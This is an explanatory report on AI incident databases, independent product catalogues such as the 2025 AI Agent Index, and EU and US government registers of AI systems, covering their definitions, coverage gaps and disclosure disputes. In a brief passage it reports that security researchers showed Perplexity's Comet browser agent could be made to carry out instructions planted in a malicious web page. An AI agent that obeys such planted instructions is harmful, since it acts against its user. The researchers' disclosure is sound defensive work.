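# AI product and incident databases: what they record, who keeps them, and whether they change governance

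## What are AI product databases and AI incident databases?

Artificial intelligence (AI) product databases describe systems in everyday use, such as chatbots, driving software and medical tools, or list the organisations that use them. AI incident databases describe events in which such systems caused harm or nearly did. Researchers, nonprofit organisations, volunteers and public authorities keep these databases, and the best-known ones are free to read.

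These databases are young, and few laws require anyone to report AI incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that as of May 2026 only the European Union and California had such requirements, with New York to follow in 2027. Neither the EU nor California requires authorities to publish the reports, so most public information about AI failures started as news stories.

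### Three kinds of database

Suppose a hospital manager is considering buying software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. To learn what the product does and how its maker tested it, the manager can check a product catalogue, which independent researchers compile from public information. To find out which other hospitals use the software, the manager can check a government register, a list that a public authority keeps and that the makers or users of AI systems usually fill in under a law or policy. To learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, the manager can search an incident database.

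None of these can replace the others. A catalogue entry may describe a product's safety tests in detail without showing whether anyone uses it. A register may name every hospital that runs the software but omit any patient it harmed. An incident record may describe that patient's case well but leaves out the thousands of consultations that went smoothly, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the software fails.

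### Model, product and deployment

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The same model can be part of both a hospital's note-taking software and a bank's chatbot. The company that sells the note-taking software adds instructions, a microphone, a link to patient records and perhaps a check on drug doses, and the result is a product. A particular hospital's use of that product, with its own settings, staff and patients, is a deployment. The model's developer, the software company and the hospital may be three separate organisations, and each may know little about what the other two have done.

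Suppose the model occasionally gets a number wrong. A customer of the bank might read the wrong overdraft fee, or the hospital might enter a wrong dose in a medical record. The danger depends on what the product does with the number and who looks at it before anyone acts, so testing the model alone would not show how serious the flaw is. This is why people are interested in product-level information, meaning information about a named system that people can buy or use, or about one deployment of it.

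The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) similarly defines an AI system as the whole arrangement in which AI plays a meaningful role, which can include interfaces, sensors, human operators and office routines. For example, when a chatbot has the authority to change an account's login details, the harm comes from that authority as much as from the chatbot's text. The AIID's form has separate fields for the developer, the deployer and the systems involved, and editors can proceed with a record even when nobody knows which model the system used.

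That last allowance is practical, but if one faulty model is used in twenty products, its failures may be recorded under twenty names with nothing to connect them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of the field's unsolved questions whether harm from one model across many deployments is one incident or many.

### What counts as an incident

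There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025) observed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that none had emerged by July 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues still treat the question as open a year later. Three definitions matter most here because large databases apply them. AIID uses the one in Atherton and McGregor's guide. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, by Perset and Aranda (2024). The third is that of the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, which Sidhu and colleagues quote.

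| Definition | What an incident is | Does a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Yes |
| OECD | An event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury or ill health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No; it is a "hazard" |
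| AIAAIC | A sudden event, known to the public, that amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and does harm or could do so | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |

AIID's word "alleged" is important because its editors record publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether each one is true. They do ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The OECD's wording omits "alleged", and its list of harms covers more than it appears to, because Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under health, and hate speech and disinformation under breaches of rights.

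The OECD definition also covers harm from developing a system, before it is in use. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. AIAAIC's repository can include disputes over training data too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) sampled an AIAAIC record about the material on which Adobe trained its Firefly model. Such disputes can fall outside AIID, because Atherton and McGregor warn its editors against recording an event merely because someone collected data to train AI. The AI itself has to help cause the harm.

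### Near misses and hazards

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD uses "hazard" to mean anything that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, along with dangers that have not yet produced an event, such as a weakness in a system's design. AIID instead classifies near misses as incidents, and dangers that have not yet produced an event as "issues".

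AIID's editors also consider what prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor explain that an event is a near miss only if it was heading for harm until something independent of the system intervened. For example, it is a near miss when a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the victim from transferring the money. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually doesn't qualify, because its safeguard worked.

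An invented case shows how much depends on these rules. A doctor says "five milligrams", but the hospital's note-taker writes fifty, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. A pharmacist finds the dose implausible and calls the ward, so the patient never receives it. A newspaper reports what happened.

Under AIID's definition this is an incident, since the pharmacist plays the same part as the bank employee. Under the OECD's it is a hazard, so a count of OECD incidents would leave it out. AIAAIC's definition is harder to apply. The event is public and could have done harm, but a phone call between a pharmacist and a nurse is not obviously a disruption or a crisis, so two reasonable editors might disagree about whether it qualifies.

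Small changes to this example would change how the databases treat it. If the note-taker's own dose check had blocked the order, AIID would usually not count the event as an incident, while the OECD could still call the malfunction a hazard. If the doctor had corrected the draft before signing it, AIID would normally exclude the case because the error never left private drafting. If no newspaper or other public source had mentioned the event, it would probably appear in none of the three collections. Near misses seldom make the news, so they are probably much rarer in these databases than in hospitals.

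In an early set of 100 labelled incidents from the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 41 as cases where harm occurred and 15 as near misses, but could not tell for the other 44. Under the OECD's definition, at least the 15 near misses would not count as incidents, and it is unclear how to classify the 44.

Totals from different databases are just as hard to compare. In May 2024, AIAAIC held 905 incidents and AIID held 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Two months later, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid et al., 2024) put AIAAIC's total at more than 1,500 "incidents and issues". The larger figure probably includes controversies and concerns that the smaller one leaves out, since the repository is unlikely to have grown by two-thirds in two months.

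### The aviation model and the founding of AIID

The idea of collecting AI failures in one place came from air travel, where airlines and their regulators had kept a shared record of mistakes for decades. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began the work that became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, as he recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). He thought companies were repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept such a record for AI.

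The founding paper, McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), compares AI incident databases to those used in aviation. US aviation authorities store flight data and expert investigators' findings in searchable databases, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators learn from them. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor reasonably credits the databases with part of that improvement. Training and safety systems also improved over the same decades, so the figure does not show how much the databases contributed.

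The word "incident" also has a different meaning in aviation. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them first. An aviation incident is therefore an event that raised the risk of disaster, which is close to what the OECD calls a hazard. An OECD incident would count as an accident in aviation if the damage were serious enough, so readers who move between the two fields can easily misread a statistic.

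The analogy with aviation is imperfect. McGregor acknowledged at the outset that aircraft all operate in a well-defined setting, while people use AI almost anywhere. A second difference, which seems at least as important, is that aviation records often draw on official investigations with access to the wreckage and flight data, whereas AIID records usually draw on journalism.

McGregor's second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system from computer security, which gives every publicly known software weakness a number so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. AIID likewise numbers each incident and gathers all reports of it under that number. Incident 3, for example, brought together 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. People disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame, and the database included their conflicting accounts without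 a ruling on which was right.

The Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups, launched the database publicly in 2020. Its launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, describes the intended users. For example, a product manager planning a video recommender for children would search the database, find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat.

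At launch the collection held more than 1,000 reports, but they covered far fewer than 1,000 incidents because many described the same event. Some of the collection came from informal lists kept by individuals, including Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, the project he started privately in June 2019 became the AIAAIC Repository. The two databases therefore probably share some early cases, so an old incident's presence in both is only weak evidence that they found it independently.

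The organization that maintains AIID is called a "Collaborative" because McGregor expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share the data. Eight years later, he concedes that this network has not formed as he hoped, and he puts much of the blame on companies' fear of lawsuits.

Instead, several organizations keep separate databases. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to find AI incidents and hazards in news from around the world. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also mentions plans to accept direct submissions. AIID and AIAAIC take reports from anyone and review them before publication. The table compares these databases with the product catalogues and registers, and with the confidential reports that companies must file by law.

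| Database | Keeper | Unit recorded | Source of entries | Compulsory or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product catalogues | Independent researchers | A product | Public information | Voluntary |
| Government registers | Public authorities | An AI system, often in one deployment | Usually the system's maker or user | Depends on the law or policy |
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | An incident, near misses included; issues separately | News and other public documents, submitted by anyone | Voluntary |
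| AIM | OECD | An incident or a hazard | News articles, selected automatically | Voluntary; no one has to report |
| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC, an independent initiative | An incident, issue or controversy | Media, research and legal reports; public submissions | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act reports (no duty to publish) | National authorities and the EU AI Office | A "serious incident" | Companies and other bodies the Act covers | Compulsory |
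| California SB 53 reports (no duty to publish) | California Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | Developers of the most advanced models | Compulsory |

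## What do independent catalogues of AI products record?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, which are products that can plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. An agent might fill in web forms, edit files or update a company's customer records. For each agent, the index lists who makes it, which model it runs on, what it can do without asking permission, and what its maker has published about safety. Most of the team work at universities, including Cambridge, MIT and Stanford, and two members received stipends from MATS, a research programme.

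### How the researchers chose and described 30 products

The team began by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant agents, which produced 95 candidates. They compared these with three existing lists and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. Each candidate then had to pass three tests:

- Agency: the product works with limited supervision, pursues a broad goal over several steps, changes things in its environment and adapts to new tasks. In practice it had to manage at least three uses of a tool without step-by-step instructions.
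- Impact: the product attracts at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or appears on one of four lists of prominent AI companies. One of these was enough.
- Practicality: the public can get the product, set it up without engineering skills and use it for general purposes.

The last requirement excludes many products. GitHub Copilot is left out because it only writes code, while Claude Code is included because it can do other kinds of work by writing code. The hospital manager in the earlier example would find nothing here about note-taking software, because it does one job in one field.

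Of the 30 products that passed the screening, 12 are chat assistants, 5 control a web browser or a device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven of the paper's authors filled in 45 fields for each product. Four fields hold the screening figures, such as search volume, and the other 41 fall into six categories. The annotators divided the work by category so that the same specialist could judge a given question for every product. A second annotator reviewed every answer. The annotators used documentation, company websites, demonstrations and other public material, and sometimes opened an account to look at the product, but they didn't test how any agent behaves.

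### One entry, field by field

The paper prints one entry in full, the one for Anthropic's Claude Code, because it has no blank fields. Users type requests to Claude Code in a terminal, the text window where programmers give a computer commands.

| Category | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Screening figures | 348,625 searches in the peak month; developer valued at $183 billion; 50,700 GitHub stars; developer on three of the four lists |
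| Product overview | Name, description and website; first release in February 2025; advertised as a coding agent; $20 to $200 a month; individual and business customers; classed as a chat product |
| Company and accountability | Anthropic, a for-profit public benefit corporation in Delaware; parent company "not applicable"; terms and usage policy; Responsible Scaling Policy as its safety framework; six security, privacy and management standards |
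| Technical capabilities | Any Claude model, at the user's choice; reads and changes files, runs commands and connects to outside tools; keeps its memory in text files; closed source |
| Autonomy and control | Levels 1 to 4 on a five-level scale; asks permission to run commands or edit files; shows a summary of its reasoning; the user can stop it at any time |
| Ecosystem interaction | Usage policy forbids posing as a human; web requests carry recognisable names but come from no published set of addresses; company says it obeys websites' "do not crawl" signals, though some site operators have reported otherwise |
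| Safety, evaluation and impact | Training to refuse malicious instructions; optional isolation from the rest of the computer; misuse tests and outside attack tests; a reward scheme for people who report flaws; one known incident, an espionage campaign that used AI |

The autonomy fields are probably the most useful to a buyer. The scale runs from Level 1, where the user directs everything, to Level 5, where the user can only watch. Claude Code spans four levels because users can switch on automatic approval, which lets it take several steps without asking. Two offices that buy the same product could therefore face quite different risks, depending on how they set it up.

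Staufer and colleagues report that Claude Code has information in all eight safety fields, but this means only that the annotators found something to enter in each one. The field for the types of risk that Anthropic evaluated and the field for the results contain the same sentence, which refers readers to a section on misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Readers therefore learn that Anthropic tested for misuse, but have to open the system card to find out how the tests went.

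### How to read a blank

The annotators wrote "none found" when they could find no public information, "none" when they had confirmed that something did not exist, and "not applicable" when the question did not fit the product.

Suppose the field for outside testing is "none" for one product and "none found" for another. The first product has had no outside test. The maker of the second may have commissioned one and kept the report private, or published it somewhere the team didn't look, so a careful buyer would ask the maker for it. "None found" is even less informative in the field for known incidents, because the product may never have failed, or it may have failed without anyone reporting it.

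The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. In the safety category, 135 of 240 fields were empty. If both totals count blanks in the same way, 56% of the safety fields were empty but only 8% of the others. Companies evidently publish much less about the safety of their products than about other aspects of them.

The makers of 25 products had disclosed no internal safety test results, and the team found no information about third-party testing for 23 products. Yet nine products came with published capability test scores. Business platforms had the most gaps in the safety category (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%).

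Only four products had safety evaluations specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because elsewhere the paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having their own system cards, and the evidence for Claude Code comes from the underlying model's card.

The annotators had instructions not to count tests of the underlying model alone. That seems right for a product catalogue, but it means that a business platform that runs on a GPT model can have an empty evaluation field even though OpenAI tested the model at length.

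The entry for Perplexity's Comet, a browser that can act on its user's behalf, is sparse but informative. Comet works at Levels 4 and 5, and the team found no safety evaluation of the agent, no outside testing and no benchmark results. The incident field records that security researchers had shown Comet could be made to carry out instructions planted in a malicious web page. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but no results for Comet.

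The catalogue usually lists which models a product runs on, and almost all the products use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This information could help with a problem from the previous section, that one faulty model may cause failures under many product names. But nine of the 13 business platforms let the customer choose among models from different companies, so for those the catalogue can't show which model was running when something went wrong.

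### Asking the companies

Companies could have filled many of the blanks themselves. On December 12, 2025, the team sent each one its draft entries and asked for corrections by January 11, a period that included the winter holidays. According to Staufer and colleagues, 23% responded in some form and only "4/30" gave substantive comments, so most entries were published without a substantive check by the companies. The 30 appears to count products, since the full list on the AI Agent Index website comes from only 22 developers.

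*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run. Each developer's score covers its flagship model and comes from 100 one-point questions about how the company built the model, what the model can do, and how people use it. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the average was about 41.

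Stanford CRFM contacted 23 companies for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven (30%) agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% of the companies contacted in 2024. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public information, and the index omits the remaining ten. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

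All 13 companies then saw their draft scores, and many disputed them by email or in meetings. On average, a company clarified or corrected about 19 answers, and its score rose by almost 10 points. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote.

Part of this second gap arises because companies can reveal information that outsiders can't find, such as how they organise their staff. But the companies that declined may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six questions that a company can score on only by publishing something, such as its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that declined did score lower, but by much less than the twofold gap in total scores, so both explanations probably hold.

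Researchers also miss public information. For the six companies without reports of their own, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside the human search. The agent found relevant information that the people had overlooked on an average of 13 questions per company, while the people did better on eight. Experts still had to check the agent's findings because some looked relevant but weren't.

The AI Agent Index also relied on human searching, but used GPT-5.2 to check the answers afterwards. Some of its 227 blanks therefore probably reflect facts that were public but hard to find, and others reflect facts that a company would have supplied if it had replied. The overall pattern should still hold, because only a very uneven search would produce seven times as many gaps in the safety fields as elsewhere, but individual blanks are less reliable.

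### Asking the people who run the systems

Neither index shows how an organisation uses AI from day to day. To document this, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, interviewed people who build, run or maintain AI systems at work. Over five months they sent more than 80 invitations, as well as messages to mailing lists, and gathered the 20 cases that make up the first release of Fabric, a public repository of AI deployments.

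Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. One researcher usually asked questions while another drew a diagram of the workflow, which the interviewee corrected on the spot. The researchers then sent the interviewee a summary for approval. An entry includes the diagram and gives the sector, the task, the reason for using AI, the risks, and the checks on the system.

The paper explains the diagrams with an imaginary social media platform. An AI system judges whether a post breaks the rules and gives a confidence score. The platform automatically removes posts that score above a threshold. A human moderator reviews the rest, and a second moderator must confirm any decision to remove one. The diagram shows which posts no human checks. Public documentation seldom reveals this, because the organisation using the product usually sets the threshold.

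Jorgensen and colleagues expected to find three degrees of human control but found four. In the first, the AI output is final. In the second, it is final only under certain conditions. In the third, a person must approve every output. In the fourth, a person leads the work and may use the output as one part of it. The researchers separately recorded where each rule came from, on a scale from one developer's habit to government regulation.

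Fabric names an organisation only if it asked to appear, so outsiders can't check an unnamed organisation's entry against news reports or match it to an incident record. The researchers found participants through personal networks, research partners and introductions from earlier interviewees. Organisations with weak controls had little reason to volunteer, so the 20 cases probably make oversight look better than it usually is.

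### Disclosure, age and coverage

All of these projects depend on what companies or their staff choose to reveal, and an open company can still sell a dangerous product. Claude Code has the most complete safety information in the AI Agent Index, and that information includes a known espionage campaign. The Transparency Index gives points for some admissions of ignorance. If a developer does not know how much energy its training used because a cloud provider holds the figures, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence that IBM answers questions, but not that its model is safer than one from a company that scored 40.

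Staufer and colleagues recognise that people may cite their entries to make weak safety measures look respectable. To guard against this, they separate "none found" from "none" and publish the whole dataset so that anyone can check a claim. These steps protect against misquotation, but they don't show whether a company's safeguards work. That would require testing the product with its tools switched on, which the researchers call for but did not do.

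A second problem is that the entries go out of date. The AI Agent Index describes products as they stood on December 31, 2025, and 24 of the 30 had launched or received a major update to their agent features in the previous two years. Claude Code's safety fields refer to one model, so they no longer apply when users move to the next. The index has saved copies of its web sources and an open correction form, but few companies responded when the team wrote to them directly, so there is little reason to expect more from the form.

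The AI Agent Index team also argues that an old snapshot remains useful as a baseline for measuring later change. That requires the questions to stay the same, and so far they haven't. According to the index's *Further Details* page, the 2024 edition covered 67 systems, including robots and research tools. For 2025 the team rewrote the selection rules and cut the list by more than half. It kept only nine fields unaltered, adapted 16 from older ones, added 16 and dropped eight. The team found little public information about safety in both editions, but the differences between their figures don't measure progress. One explanation for the fall in responses is that the earlier edition included agents from academic groups, which replied more often.

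The Transparency Index has the same difficulty. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 questions were new, many of the old ones had become stricter, and the set of companies had changed. Specific facts that companies stopped disclosing are more direct evidence. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Wan and colleagues have good evidence that some companies became more secretive, but the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much.

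The AI Agent Index is smaller partly because Staufer and colleagues chose depth over coverage. One commercial directory lists more than 600 agents, and researching 45 fields for each would have required at least 27,000 answers. They argue that the most widely used agents are likely to matter most, but accept that smaller products may carry risks the index misses. They searched only in English and Mandarin and left out agents that AI companies use only internally, about which the public knows even less.

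The catalogues contain little about particular users, and adding more products would not fill that gap. Claude Code's entry describes its customers only as individuals and businesses that use it for coding and prototyping. Fabric describes deployments in detail but usually withholds the organisation's name. A hospital that wants to ask another hospital about its experience with a product would have to find one elsewhere, perhaps in a government register.

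## What do government registers of AI systems record?

Authorities in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have each started a register of AI systems. The EU's is the broadest because it covers private companies as well as public bodies, but most of the duties behind it don't begin until December 2027. The other three are already running and cover only AI that public bodies use.

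### Who must register in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing or the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device.

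Only Annex III systems have to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database. The database should eventually include emergency triage software, but probably not software that drafts doctors' notes, and not a scanner that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The duty to register comes from Article 49 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 49* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, names three groups:

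- Providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, must register each Annex III system before they start selling it.
- Deployers, which use AI systems in their work, must register that use if they are public authorities or act on behalf of one.
- Providers whose system has an Annex III use, but who have concluded that it is not high-risk, must register the system anyway.

Private deployers have no such duty. If a supermarket chain buys software to screen job applicants, the software's maker must register the product, but the chain doesn't have to register its use. An applicant could therefore learn that the product exists without learning which employers use it.

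### What an EU entry contains

Annex VIII of the Act lists the fields in three sections, one for each group. The table follows the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, which includes the 2026 changes. The table's last column shows which fields remain for systems used in policing, migration, asylum or border control.

| Entry | Main fields | For policing, migration and borders |
|---|---|---|
| Section A: high-risk system, registered by its provider | Provider's contact details; trade name; purpose; data used and how the system works; whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled; any certificate; countries where it is available; declaration of conformity; instructions for use | Contact details, trade name, purpose, status and countries |
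| Section B: system that its provider considers exempt | Provider's contact details; trade name; purpose; legal condition for the exemption; status | Contact details, trade name, purpose and status |
| Section C: use by a public authority | Authority's contact details; link to the provider's entry; summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where one was required, data protection | Contact details and link |

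The instructions for use may be the most valuable item, because the Act requires them to include the system's accuracy and known risks. Section C is also informative, since an authority has to summarise how it thinks the system could affect people's rights. No field covers incidents, and reports of serious ones go to the authorities separately, although a status of "recalled" would strongly suggest that one had occurred.

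The shorter entries for policing and migration go into a non-public section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. This section does not include the impact assessments. Article 49 also omits from these entries the legal ground on which a provider decided that its policing system was exempt.

Providers of AI systems used as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity must register them nationally rather than in the EU database. Article 49 of the EU AI Act has no rule on whether the public may see those national lists.

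### The dispute over exempt systems

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. The software is presumed to be high-risk because Annex III of the EU AI Act covers hiring. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a preparatory task, but the company itself decides whether its software qualifies. If it decides wrongly, people outside the company may not notice unless it has to register the decision.

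The Commission proposed abolishing this registration as part of a package to simplify the Act. In the Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a January presentation to member states, officials called the change a proportionate way to reduce companies' paperwork. They argued that the conditions for the exemption would stay the same. A provider would still have to document its reasoning, and the Commission was preparing guidelines on what to include.

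More than 50 organisations objected in a joint letter, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*. They argued that regulators would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, so they could not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. People affected by a system would not know there was an exemption to challenge. Careful companies could lose business to competitors that exempted themselves too readily.

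The letter also quoted the Commission's own estimate that not having to register would save each company about €100 and at most two and a half hours on average. This is the critics' best point, because €100 is very little compared with losing the only public record of these decisions. The Commission could still reasonably say that small costs add up across many rules.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept the registration but shortened the entry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, deletes from section B the summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption (point 7) and the list of countries where the system is available (point 9). According to the preamble, the cut makes the requirements more proportionate, and national authorities can still ask to see a provider's full assessment.

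Campaigners had opposed the shorter form before its adoption. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), an open letter from a network of digital rights groups, pointed out that providers have both pieces of information readily available. It described one of them as the reason for self-exemption. That description is slightly too strong, because point 6 survives and providers must still name the legal condition they rely on. For example, the maker of the hiring software would have to state that the software does only a preparatory task, but would no longer have to explain publicly why sorting applicants counts as preparatory.

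Losing the list of countries may do more damage. A Portuguese regulator can ask for the assessment of any exempt system sold in Portugal, but the entries no longer show which systems those are. The provider's address is a poor substitute, since a company in Ireland may sell across the EU. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by nine organisations, welcomes the decision to keep the registration duty but argues that regulators and affected people will find it harder to check whether providers classify their systems correctly.

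### When the EU database will fill up

Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but the duty to register is in Article 49, which is in section 5. On a literal reading, that duty therefore began on August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in section 1, so they don't apply until December 2027, and it is hard to see what a provider would have to register before then.

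Older systems may stay out of the register for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date and never significantly changes its design, the Act's high-risk rules generally don't apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, but their providers and deployers have until August 2, 2030 to comply. So for several years, a system's absence from the register will be weak evidence that nobody uses it.

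The European Commission has put a trial version of the database online. Its *Deployments* page lists 22 uses of AI, but they look like test data (one user is "Demo Deployer"), so they aren't reliable evidence of real use.

### The US inventory

American federal agencies have published lists of their AI uses for several years. President Trump first required these lists by executive order in 2020, and Congress later put the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells agencies what to report each year.

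Each entry in this register covers a "use case", a particular purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so one product can appear many times. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 general fields, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its stage of development, the vendor, the data behind it, whether it involves personal information, and any demographic variables it uses.

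Agencies must fill in nine more fields if a use is both fully deployed and "high-impact". In practice, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences for people. The nine fields cover testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation. Seven are multiple-choice, and only the one about potential impacts requires an explanation in the agency's own words. Agencies don't have to fill in these fields for pilots, even though a pilot can affect real people.

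The exemptions are wide:

- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't submit inventories, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems.
- Agencies can omit basic and applied research, unless its purpose is an application for the agency's own use or the AI already influences decisions about individuals.
- Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and transcribing meetings. OMB's reason is that it would be impracticable to list every instance of AI in ordinary office software. High-impact uses still need their own entries.
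- Agencies can withhold a use from the public where the law allows, for instance under the exemptions in the freedom of information act.

OMB limits what agencies can withhold as sensitive. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. It can't withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment, to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or merely because the public never deals with the system. Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies follow these rules, since they can't see what was withheld.

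An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safety requirement for a particular system. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. If the use is secret, they must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements they waived for each.

### What a patient can learn from one entry

The Department of Veterans Affairs runs a large network of hospitals. It reported 215 high-impact AI uses for 2025, more than any other agency, and one of them is titled "Summarization of Clinical Data", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). A doctor may have read such a summary instead of a veteran's full medical file.

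From the title and the agency, she can learn that the department has, or is developing, an AI system for this purpose. If the department has completed OMB's general fields, she can also find out what problem the system is meant to solve, what it produces, who sold it, when it went into use and whether it handles personal information. The entry may link to a privacy assessment and should give an email address for questions.

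If the system is fully deployed, she can check whether the department tested it beforehand and whether patients can appeal. But a "yes" about testing doesn't show how often the summaries left out an allergy or an old operation, and OMB has no field for error rates or past incidents. The location field names only the bureau or component, so she may not be able to tell whether her own hospital uses the system. No entry can show whether her doctor used it on her file, so she would have to ask the doctor.

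The Department of Veterans Affairs' 2025 AI inventory was less detailed than its 2024 inventory, which described how the department managed risk and protected veterans, according to Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. She told FedScoop that the department may be just as careful as before and may only have published less (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

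### Why the US total is a poor measure of AI use

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 use cases. News reports put the growth since 2024 at either 69% or 105%, depending on the 2024 total they use. Government Executive used 1,757, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives roughly 2,133, which produces the lower percentage.

Even 69% overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the whole increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much, but that it had begun to report research and development uses it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51%. Other agencies may have changed their reporting too, so actual use could have grown by even less.

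Many of the entries also describe systems that are not yet in use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the 3,611 entries were in use or on trial. Most of the others were still in development or procurement, and agencies had retired about 9% of the total.

### Who decides what is high-impact

In both the US and the EU, the body that fills in the form largely decides how much it has to disclose. A US agency judges whether its own system is high-impact, and it can skip the nine risk fields if it decides the system is not.

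Under President Biden, federal agencies had to give extra information about AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety. Since 2025, under President Trump, they have had to do so only if the AI is the principal basis for the outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which studied the inventories from 2023 to 2025, found that the share of AI uses flagged fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although the number flagged rose from 351 to 445.

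The study also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 were still flagged in 2025 and 32 were not. Another eight were flagged in 2025 but not in 2024. The 32 that lost the flag include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including systems that help triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said it removed the flag because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

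So the category still contains systems under the new test. But the matching misses any system whose name changed, and agencies may rename the systems that they also reclassify. OMB asks for a permanent identification number to solve this problem, but some agencies don't maintain one.

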